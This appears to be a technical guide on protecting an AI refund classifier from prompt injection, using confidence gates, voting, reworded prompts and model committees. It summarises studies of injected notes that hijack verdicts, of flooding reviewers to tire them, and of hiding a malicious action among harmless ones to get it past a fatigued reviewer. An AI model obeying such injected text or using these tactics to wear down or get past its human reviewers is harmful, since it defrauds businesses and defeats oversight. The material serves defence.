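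The shop should also be cautious about a single good test result. For GPT-6 Luna, the gate missed 67% of the plain note's hijacks in the first news run and 36% in the larger one. To test how much the threshold sample mattered, Yao and colleagues kept the larger run's test articles fixed and repeatedly drew 100 of its 500 other articles to set the threshold. In 95% of the draws, the missed share was between 24% and 64%, and the actual false alarm rate was between 3.2% and 8.2%. With 300 articles, the range for the missed share narrowed to 28–46%. A few hundred claims are therefore a sensible minimum for setting the threshold, even though the formula can be used with 19.

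### Ten thousand refund claims

The effect on the shop depends on how many claims contain injected text. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 claims in a month, 200 of them are attacks, and its classifier responds as GPT-6 Luna did in the larger news run. At the target rate of 5%, the gate would send staff 490 of the 9,800 honest claims. At the actual rate in that run, 5.5%, it would send about 540.

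| Attack | Hijacked verdicts | Stopped by the gate | Paid automatically | Honest claims sent to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain note | about 130 | about 83 | about 47 | 490 |
| Certain note | 200 | about 10 | about 190 | 490 |

The staff read about six honest claims for each hijack the gate stops if the attacks use the plain note, and about 50 if they use the certain note. In either case, they read 490 honest claims a month, which takes 24.5 hours if each claim takes three minutes.

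These figures are only an illustration, because refund claims differ from news articles. The random category in the news test often didn't suit the article, whereas *approve* is a believable verdict for almost any refund claim, so refund hijacks could be more frequent or produce verdicts with higher confidence. But a shop whose honest claims nearly all get very high confidence could set a stricter threshold without creating more work.

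The shop can make better use of the same staff hours by sending only low-confidence approvals to a person. A dishonest customer wants *approve*, so a low-confidence *refuse* is unlikely to be a successful attack. If 60% of the honest claims, or 5,880, get *approve*, staff who can read 490 of them can handle a false alarm rate of 8.3% on approvals instead of 5% on all claims. Nobody then reviews doubtful refusals in advance, although a customer who is wrongly refused has a reason to complain, unlike one who is wrongly paid. Hu and colleagues describe a similar example from TypeSafe's documentation, in which a bank's program approves a transfer only when the confidence is above 0.9 and passes anything below 0.5 to a person.

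### Fixed thresholds under attack

*JevAdvBench* tests a confidence threshold of 0.8, the value in one of TypeSafe's examples. Hu and colleagues applied it to questions with options or ratings that Jev had already answered correctly with confidence of at least 0.8. When they sent the same questions again, 99.4% of the answers met the threshold, and none of those was wrong.

After the attacks, 58.7% of the answers still passed the gate and 23.5% of those were wrong, so 13.8% of attacked requests ended in a wrong automatic action. That is the average over all twelve kinds of attack, and the rate varied widely among them. When the attacker swapped words for synonyms, 78.6% of the answers passed and fewer than 1% of those were wrong. When the attacker added a command to replace the task, 42.1% passed and 98.1% of those were wrong, so about 41% of these requests ended in a wrong action. With invalid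 arguments, the share was about 27%.

At a threshold of 0.99, only 37.7% of the answers to attacked requests passed and were automated, and 7.9% of those were still wrong. Wrong actions had therefore fallen to about 3% of attacked requests. A shop could consider that a success, but people would have to handle the other 62% of those requests.

Under the same attacks, the open decision model Decider-4B gave 78.5% of its answers with confidence above 0.8, and 42.5% of those were wrong. Kev-4B, another open decision model of about the same size, gave 51.0% of its answers above that threshold, and 4.8% of those were wrong. A shop that automated answers above 0.8 would be exposed to fraud if it used Decider-4B and would have a long queue for human review if it used Kev-4B.

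*JevBreak* also found large differences between models. On GPT-6 Luna, an attacker could turn about one in five confident decisions into confident wrong ones. On Jev and two other models, the share was between 0.3% and 4.9%. GPT-6 Luna's share is much lower than the 95% that Yao and colleagues found with the certain note, but the attackers in *JevBreak* had no particular reason to push the confidence higher, because an attack counted as a success once the model returned the wanted label, whatever its confidence.

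The gate worked in *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), which tested Jev as a safety filter that could block a request, send it for review or let it pass. Jev flagged 79 requests in their original form. The strongest attack made its verdict more lenient for 19 of them, including 7 that received a pass. All 7 had a confidence below 0.7, so the gate sent them to a reviewer. Seven cases are not many, and this attack worked by lowering a severity rating, which may spread the probability over neighbouring levels and so reduce the confidence, whereas the certain note pushes all the probability towards one label.

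Smaller open-weight models did not show the same helpful pattern. Azizi and colleagues found that sending the least confident 10% of ordinary traffic to reviewers cut fail-open errors under attack in these models only from 60% to 54%.

### Flooding the reviewers

An attacker can also do harm without a hijack, by lowering the confidence of correct answers so that people have to handle cases the program would have settled. Hu and colleagues list this as a second goal. In their test at a threshold of 0.8, attacks raised the share of answers sent to a person from 0.6% to 41.3%, although most of those attacks were trying to change the answer. In *JevBreak*, attacks that failed to produce the wanted label still pushed 66% to 91% of the attacked confident decisions below a threshold of 0.85.

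At the rate of 41.3%, 1,000 manipulated refund claims would add about 413 to the 490 honest claims already in the shop's queue. The attacker might want to delay other customers' refunds, or to tire the staff before sending the claim that matters. To get claims into the queue, the attacker only needs to include text that makes them confusing.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how a tired reviewer changes the value of a gate. The simulated reviewer checks actions that a coding agent wants to take, such as deleting files. After ℓ reviews, the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

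r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do without losing concentration. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them after 50 reviews, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

In this simulation, sending more actions to the reviewer helped only up to a point. With C = 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending everything let 57% through. Turan then hid one malicious action behind harmless ones. When the gate sent 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When the gate sent 26%, the chance stayed at zero until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

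Turan chose the fatigue curve and did not measure it on people, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about a real refund desk. The best review rate also depends on the test set, which has 125 mostly difficult actions. Still, the simulation shows that a false alarm does more harm than taking three minutes of someone's time if it makes the next decision worse.

*Same Attack, Different Judge* also tried to flood the review queue with harmless requests, each with an added sentence saying that its wording might sound alarming. This did not work against Jev, but a shop still has to test its own model for this risk too.

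The shop can limit the damage outside the model by requiring a genuine order number before a claim reaches the classifier and restricting how many claims each customer may submit. When the queue is full, the program should delay payment. If it instead lowered the threshold to clear the backlog, an attacker could flood the queue to get a false claim paid.

Reviewers also need enough information to do better than the model. A staff member who reads only the claim may believe the invented supervisor too, so the queue should show the order record and the staff log beside it. Lan and colleagues show how much depends on the reviewer, although they used GPT-5.5 instead of a person. To miss at most 1% of attacks, each system they tested had to send more than 91.8% of all texts to this reviewer. They had set the reviewer to miss as few attacks as possible, and during calibration it wrongly flagged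 98.6% of harmless texts. The combined systems blocked between 41% and 46% of harmless texts.

### Ordinary doubt and the order of the queue

A confidence gate is much more useful for what it was designed to catch, honest claims that the model finds hard to classify. Brom and Weigang tested Jev and five versions of Laya, an open-weight decision model, on ordinary inputs, and found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. If a customer writes that a kettle "works, mostly", low confidence is a good reason to have a person read the message.

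The shop may want a guarantee about the verdicts that pass, for example that 95% of them are right. To set a threshold that meets it, the shop needs past claims with correct labels. It should not simply take the lowest threshold at which 95% of those past verdicts were right, because some thresholds reach 95% by luck and this choice favours them. In Brom and Weigang's tests, thresholds chosen this way failed to meet the guarantee in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn then Test, a method that accepts a threshold only if the sample gives strong statistical evidence for the required accuracy, met it in all 190, but failed in two of six cases on newly collected inputs.

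To be 95% confident that more than 95% of the verdicts above a threshold are right, the shop has to check at least 59 of them and find no errors. If the accuracy were exactly 95%, the chance of 59 correct verdicts in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If a few of the checked verdicts are wrong, the shop has to check many more.

The guarantee also holds only for the kind of text in the sample. Brom and Weigang set Jev's threshold on English requests, aiming for 95% accuracy, but it met that target in only 8 of 51 other language versions. Ordinary typing errors also broke a guarantee based on clean text, so a shop whose customers write on their phones should leave the typing errors in its sample.

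Staff can also use confidence to decide which claims to read first. The shop could multiply each refund by one minus the confidence, so that a £300 claim at 0.70 counts as £90 and a £40 claim at 0.55 as £18, and put the largest amounts at the top. Yao and colleagues also recommend ordering a review queue by confidence, lowest first, as long as low confidence separates hijacks from other verdicts on that task. On news, it partly separated them even for the certain note. On film reviews, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash had an AUROC of 0.51 for that note's hijacks, so ordering the queue by confidence would have brought them to a reviewer about as soon as ordering it at random.

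## Asking several times and taking a vote

Before the refund shop sends a doubtful claim to its staff, it can ask the model again. Wang, Wei and colleagues developed the usual method, self-consistency, for problems that take several steps of reasoning (*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, 2022). Their prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. The software samples several replies, so that the reasoning varies, and keeps the most common answer regardless of the reasoning behind it. The method needs no training or labelled examples, and it raised accuracy on all four language models they tested.

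It helps because a model can reach the same answer in many ways. At a temperature of zero, the model produces a single line of reasoning. Suppose that this line ends in *refuse*, but 70% of the replies the model could write about the same claim end in *approve*. One call at temperature zero returns *refuse*, while a vote among sampled replies usually returns *approve*. The vote estimates each label's probability over all the reasoning the model might write:

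P(label) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(label given that reasoning)

Voting therefore helps little when the model writes no reasoning. If the reply is a single token, a vote among many samples just finds the label with the highest probability, which one call at temperature zero also returns. A typed decision model returns all the probabilities in one call, so the shop has little reason to send it the same request five times.

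### Counting refund verdicts

With a general language model, the shop's program can send each claim five times, read the verdict field of each reply and count the labels. A schema helps keep the count complete. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports a pilot test in which about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's free-text replies had no readable verdict because they ran past their length limit. Requiring a schema reduced this to almost zero.

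The program also needs a rule for split votes. Five votes among four options can divide 2–2–1, or 2–1–1–1 with *approve* in the lead even though three of the five votes went to other labels. The shop should require at least three votes for any label and send everything else to its staff. Since a wrong payment is harder to undo than a wrong refusal, it could require four votes for *approve*. Missing replies should count against payment, as should votes for *refer* and *insufficient evidence*. If the program dropped missing replies, two votes for *approve* out of two readable replies would look unanimous.

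Five calls cost about five times as much as one. If the program sends them all at once, the customer waits only for the slowest. Sending them one at a time takes longer but can save money, because the program can stop as soon as a label has three votes, since the remaining calls can't change the majority. If there are only two possible labels and each call is right 80% of the time, the program makes 3.6 calls on average.

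### Which mistakes a vote repairs

Suppose again that only *approve* and *refuse* are in play, and that each call is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least three of five votes are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Suppose a model answers five times independently, and each answer is right with probability p. When p is 0.8, the majority is right with probability 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.94, so voting removes more than two thirds of the errors. When p is 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.32, so voting makes the result worse. With more than two labels, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, as long as it is more likely than each of the others.

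The increase from 80% to 94% assumes that every claim is equally hard. In practice, a model gets some claims right every time and others wrong every time. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical claims on which a single call is also right 80% of the time.

| Kind of claim | Claims | Chance that one call is right | Right after one call | Right after five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 700 | 100% | 700 | 700 |
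| Unstable, right label leads | 120 | 70% | 84 | 100 |
| Unstable, wrong label leads | 40 | 40% | 16 | 13 |
| Always wrong | 140 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 800 | 813 |

Accuracy now rises from 80% to 81.3%, and even an unlimited number of votes would raise it only to 82%. Voting helps with just one of the four groups. The day-34 claim belongs in the last group if the model miscounts the days the same way each time.

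Real gains from voting are closer to those in the table below than to those the simple formula predicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, asked three open-weight models whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, and ran each model three times. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries. The fourth column applies the formula for three independent votes, 3p² − 2p³, to the score of a single run, to estimate roughly what voting would score if the errors were independent.

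| Model | One run | Majority of three | If errors were independent | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 64% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 78% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 89% | 79.2% |

The most accurate model gained the least from voting and fell furthest short of the independent figure. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling lowers accuracy, but the drops are at most 0.7 points, about the same as the usual variation between runs. The case for voting therefore depends on the gain from taking the majority answer.

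A standard formula from survey statistics expresses the overlap between votes as an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of votes and r is the correlation between the errors of two calls, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the calls are always right or wrong together. Five votes with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent votes. More calls hardly help, because the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

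The shop can estimate r by sending the model a few hundred claims with known answers, twice each. Among the 1,000 invented claims, two calls are both wrong 16.5% of the time, compared with 4% if errors were independent. The correlation is (0.165 − 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.78, so five votes count as about 1.2 independent votes. This effective count describes how much the average of the votes varies. It does not predict the majority's accuracy, but a developer can treat it as a warning before paying for 20 calls per claim.

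### How often verdicts change

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how many votes it takes to get a stable result. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the replies differed from the most common verdict, but the share was 2.9% on 14 of the questions and 23.6% on the other 15.

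Yagubyan then drew smaller random sets of replies and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. The table gives the number of replies needed.

| Chance of matching the 50-reply verdict | All questions | 14 stable questions | 15 unstable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| 95% | 11 | 3 | more than 50 |

The paper's abstract links the figure of 15 to a 95% chance, but its detailed results give it for 90%.

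If every unstable question had the average disagreement of 23.6%, five votes would be enough for a 91% chance of identifying the leading label. The actual number needed is 15 because some questions are close to an even split. When a model favours one label by only 55 to 45, identifying it with 95% probability takes about 270 votes. Yagubyan recommends 5 to 10 calls to find the borderline cases and 20 to 50 more for those. That makes sense for ranking models, where the verdict has to come from a model, but a refund desk has good reason to send a 3–2 split to its staff.

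Refund claims would probably give better results than these. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, so many questions had no clear winner. Yagubyan also varied the order of the two answers between calls, which may have caused some of the changes. Matching the 50-reply verdict tests only stability, since no one had checked which answer was better.

When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Repeating one wording can't reveal this, so the shop could spread its five calls over two or three wordings.

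### Why temperature zero is not enough

In Yagubyan's tests, setting the temperature to zero reduced the average disagreement between replies but did not eliminate it. Disagreement fell from 13.3% to 2.8% on GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% on GPT-4.1-mini.

Ayyagari ran four newer models ten times each, at temperature zero and with an enforced schema, on comparisons between a model's answer and a fixed reference answer. The chance that two runs disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on about one comparison in eight, and on those comparisons about 40% of pairs of runs disagreed. So the instability was concentrated in a small group of cases, as in Yagubyan's tests.

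The probable explanation is how providers run their models. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the make-up of each batch can affect that order. Some models also send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and other requests in the batch can affect which ones. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference decides which one the software picks, and a different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different verdict. Ayyagari suggested these causes, along with differences between machines, but did not test them.

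The shop should therefore store every verdict with the reply that produced it, because if a customer disputes a refusal, running the claim again may not reproduce the refusal.

### Agreement with people

Even a perfectly stable model may disagree with the people whose judgement it is supposed to replace. The simplest measure is the share of claims on which the model and the staff choose the same label, but some of this agreement is luck. If both approve 90% of claims and pick them at random, they still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of claims. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

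κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At this refund desk, 85% agreement would give a kappa of only (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.17.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 models' verdicts with human verdicts. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, models with about 85% raw agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, which can explain only part of it. They put chance agreement at about one third because there are three possible verdicts (either answer or a tie), but at that rate 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The 85% leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, and those cases probably account for much of the remaining gap.

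Kappa can also mislead when one label is very common. *From Judgments to Issues*, a 2026 study of legal judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 on one scale, even though raters gave the same score in 78.6% of cases. Nearly all the scores were the same, so chance agreement was about as high as observed agreement. A shop that approves most claims will learn more from counting its fail-open and fail-closed errors separately than from raw agreement or kappa.

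Norman and colleagues also show that stability is a poor guide to accuracy. On JudgeBench, a set of comparisons with objectively correct verdicts, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.98 for repeatability, where 1 means identical verdicts on every run. Their kappas against the correct verdicts were 0.29 and 0.84. Qwen 3 8B changed 37% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, a weakness that repeating identical calls would not have revealed.

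### Errors that every call repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for wrong answers that a model repeats every time. They asked Qwen and Llama models of different sizes questions about science and general knowledge, collecting one answer to each question at temperature zero and 15 at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer errors of other kinds, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. With a better model, the shop may therefore have fewer errors in total but a larger share that a vote cannot detect. Injected text can also cause a repeated error, since every call receives it.

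Tan and colleagues found some support for using several different models as a remedy. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. It compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices among the wrong options. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

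The two percentages measure different things. Tan and colleagues counted all of one model's repeated errors, including those on questions the other model answered correctly, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. The number of possible answers also affects how often two models give the same wrong answer. An open question has many wrong answers, but a claim for which only *approve* and *refuse* are plausible has just one, so two models that are both wrong will always agree.

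A panel can also do worse than its best member. Suppose three models make independent errors and are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time. Their majority is right 86.8% of the time, so the shop would do better to use the first model alone. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports a similar result for models that rated how safely chatbots replied to users with psychosis. The majority vote of three models had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, and the individual models had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56.

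### Vote share as a confidence score

The shop can also use the vote share as the score for its confidence gate. With five votes, the score is coarse, because a majority label can only score 0.6, 0.8 or 1. It is also imprecise. If the model answers *approve* 80% of the time, all five votes will still be *approve* about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The standard error, a measure of the typical sampling error, is √(s(1 − s)/n) for a true share s and n votes. At s = 0.8, it is 0.18 with five votes and 0.09 with 20.

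A label probability takes one call and doesn't have the sampling error of a vote share, but when the model reasons first, the probability reflects only the reasoning in that one reply. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) found that weighting votes by probability added little (*Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*). Vote share is therefore more informative for a model that reasons, while the label probability is the natural choice for a typed decision model. Both need calibration against known answers.

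Tan and colleagues compared similar scores on four models and two sets of questions. One was the entropy of the sampled answers, grouped by meaning, and the other was the probability the model assigned to its answer. The table gives the range of AUROC (0.5 is chance).

| Score | Errors that vary between samples | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Variation among samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
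| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |

Sampling was better than probability at finding errors that vary between samples in all eight comparisons. It was useless for finding repeated errors, largely by definition, because unanimous wrong answers look at least as certain as right ones. Probability was slightly better at finding repeated errors in seven of the eight comparisons, but still too weak to rely on. The answers were free text, so their probabilities also depended on word choice, and label probabilities might do somewhat better.

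### An improvement on the plain majority

A majority vote treats a narrow lead and a unanimous result alike. Dadkhahi and colleagues instead use the full vote count, and learn from a small set of labelled cases what each pattern of votes usually means. They worked on comparisons with three possible verdicts, a preference for either option or a tie, with the tie in the middle. In a system that handles refund requests, *refer* could be the middle verdict, between *approve* and *refuse*.

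Let a, f and m be the votes for *approve*, *refuse* and *refer*, and n their total. The method computes two quantities, the lead of one side over the other and the share of middle votes:

s = ½ ln((a + 1) / (f + 1))

t = ln((m + 1) / (n + 1))

The method then gives *approve* a weight of e^(βs), *refuse* e^(−βs) and *refer* e^(η + γt), and divides each weight by the sum of all three to get probabilities. It sets β, η and γ using the labelled cases. It then picks the label with the lowest expected error, counting a confusion between *approve* and *refuse* as 2 and a confusion of either with *refer* as 1.

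Suppose the fitted values are β = 1, η = 2 and γ = 1. If twelve votes split into six for *approve*, one for *refuse* and five for *refer*, the probabilities are 0.32, 0.09 and 0.59, so the method returns *refer*, although *approve* has the most votes. If they split into ten, one and one, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.11 and 0.29, and the method returns *approve*.

Dadkhahi and colleagues tested this on two translation tasks and six tasks from a benchmark of chatbot answers. With 12 samples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the new method was 72.3% accurate on the mathematics task, compared with 63.5% for a plain majority, and 56.6% accurate on the factual task, compared with 42.4%. Going from 4 to 12 samples made the new method more accurate on all eight tasks but made the plain majority less accurate on six. One likely reason for the decline is that the model's most likely label was wrong in many of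 these cases, so extra votes made the wrong label more certain to win.

Part of the advantage comes from the labelled cases, which a plain majority vote does not use. The method needs few of them, and its results changed little beyond about 100. But it uses only the vote counts, so it treats a unanimous wrong verdict the same as a unanimous right one. The fit also depends on the task and probably on the prompt. Values fitted on the translation tasks worked poorly on the chatbot tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of ties ranged from 12% to 38% across three slightly different prompts. A shop that rewords its definition of *refer* should expect the votes to shift, and should then refit the values.

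## Agreement checks on text written to deceive

Voting corrects honest mistakes when the calls err independently. When a dishonest customer writes a claim to mislead the classifier, all five calls receive the same text and tend to fail together. Suppose the text makes each call return *approve* with probability 0.3, independently of the others. *Approve* then wins a five-call majority vote 16% of the time. If the probability is 0.9, *approve* wins 99% of the time. Voting therefore makes an attack less likely to succeed if it usually fails on a single call, and more likely if it usually works. Requiring four votes for *approve* lowers the two figures to 3% and 92%.

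As with ordinary mistakes, voting helps only if the outcome varies between calls on the same claim. An attack that always works on 30% of claims and never on the others still works on 30% after voting. Real attacks can be nearly this consistent. Yao and colleagues sent 100 news requests with injected text to each of their five systems three times. On four systems, all three labels agreed for 97% to 100% of the requests, and on Qwen3.8-Flash they agreed for 89%. On Kimi-K3, the plain note hijacked 15, 16 and 16 of the same 49 articles, so a majority vote would have changed almost nothing. Both models ran at temperature zero without reasoning, and sampled replies with reasoning would vary more.

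*SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model across six tasks, using text that claims the original task is finished and sets another. The model did the attacker's task 54% to 87% of the time without a defence and 34% to 45% of the time with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several replies. With a single reply that included written reasoning, the rate was 17% to 37%, lower than with self-consistency on five of the six tasks. The model ran at a temperature of 0.1, at which samples differ little, so voting might have helped more at a higher temperature.

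Majority voting helps when a deceptive text fools the classifier on only some passes. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested a classifier on 144 proposals to online organisations whose members vote on changes that software then carries out. In the malicious proposals, the description did not match what the code would do. Taking the majority of three passes raised the share of malicious proposals caught from 93.2% to 97.7%, a gain that came entirely from two borderline proposals. Using five or seven passes caught no more.

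The program must also count labels and ignore wording. *SMSR* (2026) studied false entries planted in an agent's memory. In 15 trials, the attack succeeded 14 times when the software counted identical replies and twice when it counted verdicts, though in a larger test it succeeded 37.8% of the time against verdict counting. Counting identical replies helped the attacker because honest replies varied in wording and split their vote, while the attacker's claim came back almost unchanged. The refund schema already prevents differences in wording from splitting the vote.

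### Rewording the question or asking another model

The shop can also vary the call, either by asking the same model a reworded question with the options shuffled and relabelled, or by sending the article to another system. Yao and colleagues tried both on articles that the certain note had already hijacked on one of their three language models.

| Second answer from | Hijacks for which it also gave the attacker's label |
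|---|---|
| The same model, with a reworded question | 100% |
| Another of the three language models | 99–100% |
| Microsoft's decision model | 74–75% |
| Jev 1.14 | 10–12% |

The injected note identifies the same category as correct however the question is worded or the options are ordered. A review by the same model has a similar weakness. *PlanFlip* (2026), which attacked the planning stage of multi-agent systems, found that self-review worked well on some models but collapsed on GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, where the reviewer missed what the planner had missed.

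Yao and colleagues then built a combined gate that raises an alarm if the two answers differ or if the first system's confidence is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the whole rule would flag at most 5% of ordinary articles. With a reworded question as the second answer, all 191 of the note's hijacks on Kimi-K3 and all 193 on Qwen3.8-Flash passed the gate. With Jev as the second system, only 22 of 192 and 23 of 193 passed. Jev had also given the attacker's label on these same articles, so the confidence threshold stopped no additional hijacks.

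### What a different model costs

GPT-6 Luna and Jev disagreed on 6% of the ordinary articles used to set the threshold. That alone exceeded the 5% target, so no confidence threshold could meet it. The reworded question on GPT-6 Luna also exceeded the target, with 7% disagreement. These percentages come from only 100 articles, so another sample might have met the target.

A useful second model will inevitably disagree with the first on some claims. Suppose two models each classify 95% of honest claims correctly, and the only labels are *approve* and *refuse*. If they make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the check never catches a mistake. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of honest claims. Some of these alarms reveal real mistakes, but the staff have to read them all.

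The refund desk might still accept the extra work. In the earlier example with 10,000 claims and 200 attacks a month, the desk used GPT-6 Luna with a confidence threshold, sent 490 honest claims to staff and paid about 190 attackers who used the certain note. If it dropped the threshold and referred every disagreement with Jev, it would send about 588 honest claims to staff and pay about 20 attackers. Staff would spend five more hours a month reading honest claims, plus the time needed to read the attacks that the check stopped, and the desk would avoid about 170 false payments.

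However, the shop would do about as well against this note by using Jev alone. In the same run, the note hijacked 20 of Jev's 190 verdicts (11%), almost exactly the share that passed the combined gate, so the language models added practically no resistance. All five systems had similar accuracy on ordinary articles, so using Jev alone would also have spared the reviewers most of the alarms. Pairing two systems improves on the better one only when the other resists some of the attacks that fool it.

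An attacker who knows about Jev can also write text to fool it. The text that Yao and colleagues found by querying Jev hijacked 78% of its verdicts on other articles. They did not test that text on a pair, but the combined gate uses only Jev's label, not its confidence, and much simpler claims of certainty were enough to change the language models' answers. If the same share of attacks passed at the refund desk, the desk would pay about 156 of the 200 attackers.

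Attacks tuned to a resistant model often work on weaker ones too. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a public competition, the 44 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a model to write attacks against one target and found that the attacks also worked on six others, including GPT-6 Luna. Both studies tested agents, not classifiers, but they give little reason to expect a second model to fail on different texts just because another company made it.

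### Larger committees

The most favourable results for committees come from Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They attacked five models that scored or compared answers, and counted an attack as a success if it moved a score by at least two points or changed a verdict. Their four kinds of attack succeeded 25% to 74% of the time against single models, 15% to 27% against committees of five models with different architectures, and 10% to 19% against committees of seven.

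Voting alone cannot explain a fall of that size. The strongest attack succeeded 56% of the time on the average model. If seven models each failed that often and independently, a majority of them would fail 63% of the time. The committees required 60% agreement, or five votes out of seven, which would lower the attack's success rate to 34%, but the measured rate was 19%. The most likely explanation is that the attacker had tuned each text to one model. In transfer tests, such texts worked on other models between 21% and 63% of the time. An attacker who could query the whole committee would not have this limitation.

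The mix of models also matters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports from preliminary experiments that committees drawn from one model family reduced attack success much less than mixed ones did. But Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies also share mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate, without any attack. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, who were divided on many items, so some of the unanimous errors may be defensible readings.

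*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a multiple-choice question about Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For a shop choosing a second model, testing both models on the same attacks and counting how often both give the attacker's label is therefore a better guide than checking whether they have different makers.

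### Varying the instructions

SecInfer also uses several samples but produces and combines them differently. By default it generates five replies, each under a system prompt drawn at random from a set of five. All five prompts ask for short reasoning that ends with an answer to the original question, and one also asks the model to interpret the question in a slightly unusual way. The aim is for at least one reply to stay on the task.

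The software then chooses among the replies in a way that depends on the type of task. For a fixed list of labels, it discards every reply outside the list and takes the most common label among the rest. For free text, it groups replies by meaning, picks a typical reply from each group, and uses a judge model to select the one that best fits the original instruction.

In one example, an attacker adds a film review and a request for its sentiment to a news article that a model is meant to classify by topic. Four of the five replies are *negative*, and one is the correct topic, *business*. A plain vote returns *negative*, but SecInfer discards the four invalid answers and returns *business*. A schema would also block *negative*, but it would force the model to give a news topic in those four replies, and if the topics were wrong, they could outvote the correct reply.

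On news classification, the attack that declares the task finished reduced the Llama model's accuracy from 79% to 9%. Under attack, accuracy was 81% with SecInfer and 22% with self-consistency. The attacker's task almost never succeeded with SecInfer. On tasks with a fixed list of answers, this is largely because of the filter, since the attacker's answer was usually not on the list, so the recovery in accuracy is better evidence that the method works.

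A refund attacker wants *approve*, which is one of the allowed labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and measure it. In their test most like a refund claim, where both the real task and the attacker's task were to judge sentiment, SecInfer reduced the attack's success only from 90% to 79%. Some of that 79% may not be error. In their example, the attacker adds complaints about the plot to a favourable film review, and a careful reader might also call the result negative.

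The design suits agents better, because an attacker often wants the agent to do something unrelated to the user's request. In SecInfer, the agent proposed five actions at each step, and the judge model chose the one that best matched the user's task. This lowered attack success from 37–68% to 2% or less on InjecAgent, the collection that Wu and Lim adapted for Jev.

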